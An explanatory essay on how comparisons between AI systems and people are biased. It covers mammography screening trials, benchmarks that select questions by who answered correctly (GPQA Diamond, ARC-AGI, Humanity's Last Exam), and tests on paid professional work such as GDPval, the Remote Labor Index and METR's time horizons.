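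Screening programmes need specificity well above 90% because few of the women screened have cancer. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 breast screenings in southern Denmark, of which 0.8% involved cancer. The radiologists who read each mammogram first had a specificity of 97.7%, and 18.7% of their alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 97% of alarms would be correct on a test set in which half the women had cancer.

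The Danish researchers also set an AI system's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. The system's specificity was 97.5%, 0.2 points lower than the radiologists', which resulted in nearly 500 extra false alarms. A test with 200 healthy images could not detect this difference, because 0.2% of 200 is less than one image.

### Radiologists behave differently in a test

The formula assumes that a reader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the proportion of cases with disease changes. A network with a threshold fixed in advance behaves consistently on similar images, but people may become more suspicious when they keep finding cancer.

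*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compares the original screening decisions on 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital with those of three radiologists who reread the images for the study. Half of the mammograms came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The figures below count a mammogram as flagged if either of its two readers flagged it.

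| Readers of the same 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, during routine screening | 64% | 96% |
| Study radiologists, reading the enriched set | 84% | 67% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The AI system looks slightly better than the original radiologists, with sensitivity five percentage points higher and equal specificity. Compared with the study radiologists, it misses far more cancers but raises far fewer false alarms.

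Nobody had told the study radiologists how common cancer was in the set. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and became more willing to flag an image. That is plausible, but the study also differed from screening in other ways. It used different radiologists, who didn't have the information about symptoms and past biopsies that was available during screening. A false alarm in the study also had no consequences for a patient.

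Other evidence suggests that test conditions matter more for people than for AI. According to *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI beat radiologists when the radiologists read mammograms for a study, but the two performed about equally when researchers used the decisions radiologists had made during real screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI working alone and found no sign that enrichment affected its accuracy across thresholds, although 14 studies could easily miss a moderate effect.

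Using old screening decisions biases the comparison in favour of radiologists. If radiologists recall a woman and she has cancer, a biopsy soon confirms it. If only the AI flags her mammogram, the flag counts as correct only if the cancer is found during follow-up. In the Danish data, the AI system flagged 1,166 of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 1,252 for the first radiologists. Among cancers found only after a woman had been cleared, it flagged 126 and they flagged 39.

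The result also depends on whether the AI is compared with one radiologist or two. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, from the same Danish region, reports a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for the usual process, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a further reading settles disagreements. An AI system that matches one radiologist is about ten percentage points less sensitive than the process it might replace, though the bias in the records probably exaggerates the gap.

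### What the reviews found

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) systematically reviewed 82 studies of AI that reads medical images. Only 25 tested the AI on data from outside the sample used to develop it, and only 14 of those also tested health-care professionals on the same data.

In those 14 studies, AI averaged 87.0% sensitivity and 92.5% specificity, and health professionals averaged 86.4% and 90.5%. The review called their performance equivalent. These averages use the most accurate result from each study, which probably makes them too high.

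*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies. Only nine were prospective, meaning they collected cases after the study began instead of using old records, and six of those took place in a working clinic. The median number of experts per study was four. Where the AI gave a yes-or-no answer, the median proportion of test cases with disease was 44%, far higher than in any screening programme.

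Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts described AI as at least comparable to clinicians. None of the 23 that called it superior mentioned that prospective trials were still needed.

Nagendran and colleagues found only two completed randomised trials. One tested an AI system for diagnosing cataracts in children that had been 98% accurate in an earlier, non-randomised trial. In the randomised trial, with 350 patients at Chinese eye clinics, its accuracy fell to 87%, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

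More recent reviews report some progress. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* covers 91 studies published in 2025 and finds that testing on outside data has become more common, but comparisons with clinical practice are still weak. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) included 21 studies, 18 of them retrospective and one randomised. It found that giving radiologists AI assistance improved results more consistently than using AI alone, though its search was narrow and may have missed relevant work.

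### A trial in ordinary screening

The Swedish trial tested AI assistance of this kind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who attended routine screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Half were randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

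| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and that are found before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial used them as its main outcome because finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily useful, whereas an interval cancer is one that a woman or her doctor discovered after she had been cleared.

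Random assignment removes several problems with the earlier comparisons. Nobody chose the women because they had cancer or difficult mammograms, and the two groups should differ only by chance. The radiologists were doing their normal work, in which a missed cancer or a needless recall affected a real patient. Each group also had its own follow-up, so the AI wasn't judged against decisions that other radiologists had made years earlier.

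The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to test whether AI support would raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly ruled that out.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed undetected throughout follow-up and so would not have counted as missed.

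Finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if no interval cancer is prevented. With 338 cancers found and still 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so the extra detections alone account for more than two thirds of the improvement. Some women will benefit from earlier treatment, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them, and the trial's results so far can't separate these two groups.

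The clearest benefit is a lighter workload for radiologists. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a 44% reduction in readings in the Swedish trial. They also pooled its detection results with those of two other prospective trials and found a 13% increase in cancers detected. The confidence interval ran from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase, so other programmes can't count on the Swedish gain.

The trial doesn't rank AI against people, because radiologists read the mammograms in both groups. Readings fell by 44% because one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms in the AI group, so the main comparison is between one radiologist with AI and two without it. The improvement may have come from the AI's marks on the images, or from radiologists looking harder at mammograms the AI had rated as high-risk. Measuring the AI on its own would have required a third group whose mammograms only the AI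 read.

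## Test questions selected by who answered them correctly

Several well-known AI benchmarks select questions based on who answered them correctly. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. ARC-AGI-2 contains visual puzzles that at least two people solved, and Humanity's Last Exam contains questions that leading AI models failed. Selecting questions by outcome biases any score calculated from the same answers. Medical journals select cases in a similar way when they publish ones that puzzled good doctors, but the benchmarks have explicit selection rules, so researchers can estimate the bias.

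### GPQA and its Diamond subset

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

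The Diamond subset has 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks*, two experts independently answered each question, and a question entered Diamond if both were right and most of the non-experts were wrong.

Diamond can't consist only of questions that both experts answered correctly, because their recorded accuracy on it would then be 100%, and LabIndex, a reference site for AI benchmarks, lists 81.3%. If that figure covers both experts' answers, about 74 of the 396 answers were wrong, so at least 37 questions were included despite an expert's mistake. Rein and colleagues may have accepted questions where an expert chose the wrong option but recognised the error afterwards. They discount clear mistakes of this kind elsewhere, which raises the experts' accuracy on the full set from 65% to 74%.

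### Two experts and a third

The stricter rule would keep only questions that both of two experts answered correctly. In the extreme case where every expert has a 65% chance of getting each question right, about 42% of the questions would survive (0.65 × 0.65). The two experts' recorded accuracy on these would be 100%, because the rule removes every question that either of them got wrong. A third expert seeing the surviving questions for the first time would still average 65%, because the first two experts' luck on those questions doesn't change anyone else's chances.

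Real questions vary in difficulty, so a filter also picks out some that really are easier. If p is an expert's chance of answering a particular question correctly,

new expert's accuracy = average of p³ ÷ average of p²

The average in the denominator is the share of questions that two experts both get right, and the average in the numerator is the share that three experts all get right. The second row below applies the formula to a set where half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.4, which also averages 65%.

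| Experts' chance per question | Questions kept | Recorded accuracy | A new expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% on all | 42.3% | 100% | 65% |
| 90% on half, 40% on half | 48.5% | 100% | 82% |

In both rows the recorded score is too high, but in the second row the filtered set is also easier for everyone. The correct human score for a filtered set can therefore be anywhere between the original average and the recorded score, and the only sure way to find it is to test new people.

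### The "PhD-level" claim

OpenAI recruited a new group of experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its model o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. British government evaluators give the figure as 69.7% on a page titled *GPQA*, but credit it to the original GPQA paper.

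| Experts' score | Questions | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Full set | The original experts |
| 81% | Diamond | The original experts, whose answers helped to select the questions |
| About 70% | Diamond | Experts recruited later by OpenAI |

For a model tested on Diamond, the right human baseline is the 70% scored by the newly recruited experts. The 65% comes from a different set of questions, and the 81% is inflated because the questions were selected partly by whether experts had answered them correctly. In 2024, o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question, which was about 8 points above the newly recruited experts but 4 points below the 81%.

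Selection makes a drop likely, but it may not explain all of the drop from 81% to 70%. The two scores come from different experts, and OpenAI doesn't say in its report how many it recruited, how long they had or what they could look up.

The overall score also averages over large differences between subjects. o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If the new experts scored about 70% in each, o1 was well ahead in physics, level in biology and behind in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

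The independent tester Artificial Analysis still uses the wrong human baseline for GPQA Diamond. Its page *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on the 198 Diamond questions, but both figures come from the full GPQA set. Romero and colleagues correctly use about 70% for experts on Diamond.

Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, well above all three expert scores, so the mismatch no longer affects whether the model outscores the experts. Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), and Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

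Faulty questions may account for much of the remaining gap to a perfect score. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts recheck Diamond and marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the original question writers. The other 191 make up 96.5% of the set, so a difference of a point or two between leading models may show only which one agrees more often with doubtful answers.

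### A panel at 100% and a person at 60%

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two attempts. About a third of the puzzles had several test grids, and for those a partial solution was enough.

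The benchmark's human score is often given as 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle in the final set, not that any one person solved them all. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, gives 100% for "expert panels", 60% for the average individual and about 75% for the average puzzle. The panels were made up of ordinary volunteers rather than experts.

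All three figures can come from the same answers. In an invented example, eight people try one puzzle and four solve it, while two people try another and both solve it.

- Both puzzles have at least two solvers, so the panel scores 100%.
- The success rates on the two puzzles are 50% and 100%, which average 75%.
- Six of the ten attempts succeeded, so the success rate per attempt is 60%.

Chollet and colleagues report 75% when they average by puzzle and 66% when they count every attempt at a test grid. Their paper does not contain the 60% figure, which may come from averaging each person's score.

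Selection inflated these averages much less than it did GPQA's. Before any puzzles were dropped, people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, only four points less than afterward. Each grid had about seven attempts on average, and two successes out of seven is easy to reach. If everyone had a 62% chance on every grid, the filter would raise the recorded rate by less than one point. So most of the four-point rise probably came from removing puzzles that really were too hard or unclear. But some puzzles had only two human attempts, and for those the rule was as strict as in the example with two experts.

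Counting a panel as one test-taker has a much larger effect. The first version of the benchmark had this problem on a smaller scale. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles and together solved all of them. AI systems gain even more from being pooled. Chollet and colleagues note that the best entry in a 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles, while 49% were solved by at least one entry. Comparing the best entry's 20% with a human panel's 100% would exaggerate the gap between AI systems and people.

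The best systems now score between the average person and the panel. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier. That is well above the average person on any of the three counts, but a journalist could still truthfully describe it as below the human score of 100%.

### Games that two people finished

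The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore also describes panels rather than individuals.

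The AI score also depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level. To set the baseline, the foundation ranks only the people who completed the level by how few actions they took, then uses the middle person's action count, or the higher count of the middle two. If four of the ten people finish, the baseline comes from the third-best player out of ten, and if all ten finish, it comes from the sixth-best. A score of 100% can therefore correspond to a different human rank on different levels.

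The average person would score below 100% under this formula. Anyone who gives up gets zero for the unfinished levels, and very efficient players can't offset those zeros because no game counts for more than 100%. The baseline may also be too lenient, since participants earned $5 for each game they completed and had no financial reason to save actions.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes reports that the same model scored 99.9% when a different program connected it to the games. The higher score means it was about as efficient as the baseline player, not that it played almost perfectly.

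### Questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead selected questions that leading models mostly got wrong. It contains 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A short-answer question qualified if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question qualified if at most one model got it right. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

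If the first scores had come from those same answers, they would have been close to zero. Phan and colleagues ran the models again on the finished exam:

| Model | Used in the filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
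| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The models used to filter the questions scored above zero mainly because a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time. Their scores were still too low as a measure of what they knew, because the filter had removed most of the questions they could answer reliably. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design".

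The filter can also distort comparisons between models. On the text questions, o3-mini beat o1 by 5.6 points, perhaps partly because the filter had removed questions that o1 could answer but not those that only o3-mini could. But being left out of the filter did not give a model a great advantage by itself, as Grok 2's score shows.

Phan and colleagues write of a "significant gap" between the models and human experts, but they report no human score on the exam. Nearly a thousand specialists wrote the questions, so presumably someone knew the answer to each one. The implied human score of 100% is therefore a panel result, like ARC-AGI's, but from a much larger panel. A chemist who took the whole exam would also have to answer questions far outside chemistry, such as identifying closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew and counting the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird.

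Later researchers have filtered the exam again. *FUSE* (2026), which tests ways of choosing the best of 50 answers, uses 649 of the questions and leaves out those for which none of the 50 was correct. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing methods, since no method could have chosen a correct answer, but it also raises the reported score for a single answer, which is 52.1%.

### What the filters remove and what they let in

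Selecting questions by who answered them correctly has good justifications. If two experts independently reach the author's answer, it is probably right. If skilled people with web access mostly fail, the question probably can't be solved by a quick search. The ARC-AGI filter helps exclude puzzles that make sense only to their designer. Keeping only questions that models fail removes trivial ones, which is useful when leading models all score above 90% on older tests and are hard to tell apart.

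However, keeping only the questions that models fail can also raise the share of faulty questions. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models are marked wrong on all 50 and on 150 of the sound questions. Faulty questions then make up 25% of the 200 kept, up from 5% of those submitted, before any reviewer sees them.

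Human reviewers are supposed to catch these errors, but reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later corrected many questions and estimate that experts still disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar rate in physics, where 16 of 99 closely checked questions had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The recheck of GPQA Diamond flagged only 3.5%. The comparison is rough because the checks used different standards, but the two filters would produce a difference in this direction.

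To correct biased scores, evaluators can keep the filter and then test new people and new models. OpenAI did this for Diamond by testing a new group of experts. Testing a model released after the filtering only partly corrects the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, because new models often share the weaknesses of older ones. For human scores, splitting the original testers avoids the need to recruit more. The ARC Prize Foundation could use five people's results to choose a game and the other five's to set the baseline, so that no one's success would count toward both.

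Even an unbiased score applies only to the questions that were kept, just as AlphaGeometry's score applies only to geometry problems that could be written in its input language. New testers are also hard to find for Humanity's Last Exam, because it covers more than a hundred subjects and no group of people is expert in all of them. A practical human baseline would have to cover one subject at a time, with newly recruited chemists, for example, answering only the chemistry questions.

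## Paid professional tasks and the time people are given

Completed paid work gives evaluators a human result to compare with an AI's, and two tests published in 2025 made this comparison with very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent did at least as well as the freelancer on only 2.5% of projects.

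People judged the work in both tests, so much of the gap probably comes from which tasks the researchers chose and what they counted as success.

### GDPval's blind comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A model gets the request and the files and must produce its work in a single attempt. Another expert from the same occupation then compares the two results without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The published scores cover 220 of the tasks, and comparisons took more than an hour on average.

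Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, with 47.6% wins or ties. Readers may take 50% as the point where a model equals a professional, but that is true only if there are no ties. If a tenth of comparisons end in a tie and the two sides are equally good, each side wins 45% and the model's win-or-tie rate is 55%. In general,

rate at equal quality = 50% + half the share of ties

Claude was somewhat further behind than 47.6% suggests. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude but worse on layout and appearance, so their ranking depends on how much a grader cares about each.

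Pairs of human graders in GDPval agreed only 71% of the time. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they thought the model's work was better than the professional's in 23% of them. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic and most of the rest as usable but weaker than the professional's work, so a loss in GDPval often means that the model did an acceptable job.

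The choice of tasks favours work that a model can do from a folder of files. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and in each they took the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. They left out physical work and tasks that need unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The requests also spell out the full context. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring what was missing.

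In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that a test of leading models should cover the fields where those models will matter most, so their test includes chip design and quantitative trading but omits government and real estate. Government is one of the sectors where GDPval's strongest models came closest to the professionals. Both ways of choosing fields are reasonable, but neither produces a score for the economy as a whole.

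A high win rate also saves less time than one might expect. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But somebody has to check the result, which took 109 minutes, and redo it if it isn't good enough:

time with the model = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

With GPT-5's listed win rate of 39%, this comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 246, or 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the same procedure is slower than working alone.

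### Freelance projects and the client's standard

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) looked for work that somebody had commissioned. They bought 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, added some digital work from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects in total. These include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for the published GDPval tasks.

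An evaluator reads the brief, looks at the freelancer's result and decides whether the AI's version is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which version a human made.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Because nearly all the AI work failed, agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The reported figure is therefore weak evidence of how consistently people would judge a system that passes about half the projects.

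That matters more now because scores have risen quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the best agent's 2.5% a year earlier. The same announcement reports about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The human score is 100% by construction, because the set includes only freelance projects that were completed successfully. This is another case of selection on the outcome, and it makes 41.3% hard to interpret. A second freelancer hired for the same projects would sometimes do worse than the first, and so would also score below 100%, but nobody has measured by how much.

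The automation rate also counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 design project equally. The median project cost $200, and the scored projects were worth $143,991 in total. A system that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money. Mazeika and colleagues also report dollars earned, which avoids this problem but lets a few expensive projects dominate.

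Like GDPval, the index excludes physical work and projects that require contact with other people. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and anything that evaluators can't easily view in a web browser. These rules leave out back-end programming, which is work on the parts of a website or app that users don't see. Models are relatively good at software, so this exclusion probably lowers their score, though choosing tasks for the graders' convenience can also raise scores.

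### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports how long a task a model can handle instead of comparing finished work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

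To find the horizon, METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts its average at roughly 0.6. At that value, a model with a 10-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on 10-hour tasks, 35% on 20-hour tasks and 65% on 5-hour tasks. Its chance reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 2 hours, so for an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five, the relevant horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

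The curve averages over tasks on which the model's performance may vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with a more flexible curve on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). They found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily at longer times. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

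### Whose hours count

METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates instead.

The people who do METR's tasks know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

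Failed attempts don't count toward the human time, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 8 hours, and two give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. If the other two would each have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be 8 hours. A model that solves the task would then get credit for an 8-hour task instead of a 4-hour one.

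ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's usual method probably understates them somewhat. The growth rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's strongest people worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short, which could also affect the trend.

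Long tasks are also scarce. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took people 8 hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the times for long tasks are more often estimated than those for shorter tasks. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

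### Twenty-seven hours, if a computer can check the answer

METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025.

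The hours in a 27-hour horizon describe how hard the tasks are, not how long a model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's results as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But METR says that even a model with an 8-hour horizon could not do every job, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score.

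The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, even though models from the same year had a 27-hour horizon. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

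### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks. Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the models have to find some of the context themselves. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each earned 65% of the available marks.

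A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On a task that involved analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor. By Epoch AI's standards, they were therefore "as good as a person" at that task only if the person is a contractor rather than an employee.

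A model can average 82% and pass no tasks if it does most of every task but finishes none to a professional standard. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it meets all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). Real mistakes tend to cluster, which would make complete successes more common than that.

Epoch AI's staff know what they need better than an outside grader would. But they may also prefer their own methods, and their standard applies to only one research organisation. The result is good evidence about whether Epoch AI could hand over these tasks today, but weaker evidence about office work in general.

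### One time limit can pick the winner

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had longer. In a hypothetical case, if an agent gains 5 points each time its time doubles, and a person starts lower but gains 15, the person eventually overtakes the agent.

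| Time allowed | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 45 | 25 |
| 8 hours | 55 | 55 |
| 32 hours | 65 | 85 |

The agent beats the humans by 20 points at two hours and loses by 20 at 32 hours. Both comparisons are fair in that each side had the same time, but a researcher who ran only the two-hour comparison would publish the opposite conclusion from one who ran only the 32-hour comparison.

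People start slowly because they have to read the instructions, learn how the code works and wait for their first experiments to finish. An agent reads and types much faster, so a short limit cuts into its working time far less. With more time, people can use what they have learned from early mistakes. A two-hour test measures who starts faster, which is useful if the job has to be done in two hours, but most research has no such deadline.

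Giving a person and a model the same number of hours also doesn't mean they do the same amount of work, because a company can run many copies of the model at once, as it can at the Mathematical Olympiad. Reporting scores at several time limits, along with the cost of computing, would make the test more informative.

GDPval's win rates also fall as tasks get longer, and are highest on tasks of up to two hours. The pattern resembles the RE-Bench result, but RE-Bench varied the time allowed for the same problems, whereas GDPval compares different tasks. A task that takes a professional 20 hours may differ from a 2-hour task in many ways besides length. The professionals in GDPval also didn't compete with the models on speed, since each had already taken as long as the job required.

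People may no longer outperform models on some kinds of technical work, even with longer time limits. Kinniment and colleagues report that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those tasks differ from RE-Bench's, so the result does not show how much time people would now need to overtake models on RE-Bench, or whether they still would.

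In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR compared how quickly people work with two AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Comparing the time needed for the same result avoids having to pick one time limit. But everyone in this small pilot had an AI model, so it cannot show how working with either model compares with working alone.

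### Why the same models get different results

| Measure | Tasks | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' work with full instructions | An expert prefers it or calls a tie | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | At least as good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, 2026) |
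| METR's time horizon | Mostly software, with checkable answers | Passes the check | Half of 27-hour tasks (best public models, 2026) |
| Epoch AI's test | Its own staff's work | Meets its standard for employees | No task (six models, 2026) |

The order of the leading models changes from test to test. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, although it did badly on the software engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Astra on Epoch AI's tasks.

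Longer tasks are one reason the first scores on the Remote Labor Index were so far below those on GDPval, but they can't be the main reason. If success on both tests fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's software tasks, going from GDPval's median of 5 hours to the index's 11.5 would lower GDPval's 47.6% to about 31%. The best agent on the index scored 2.5%. Success may fall at a different rate for freelance work, but the decline would have to be several times steeper to explain the rest of the gap.

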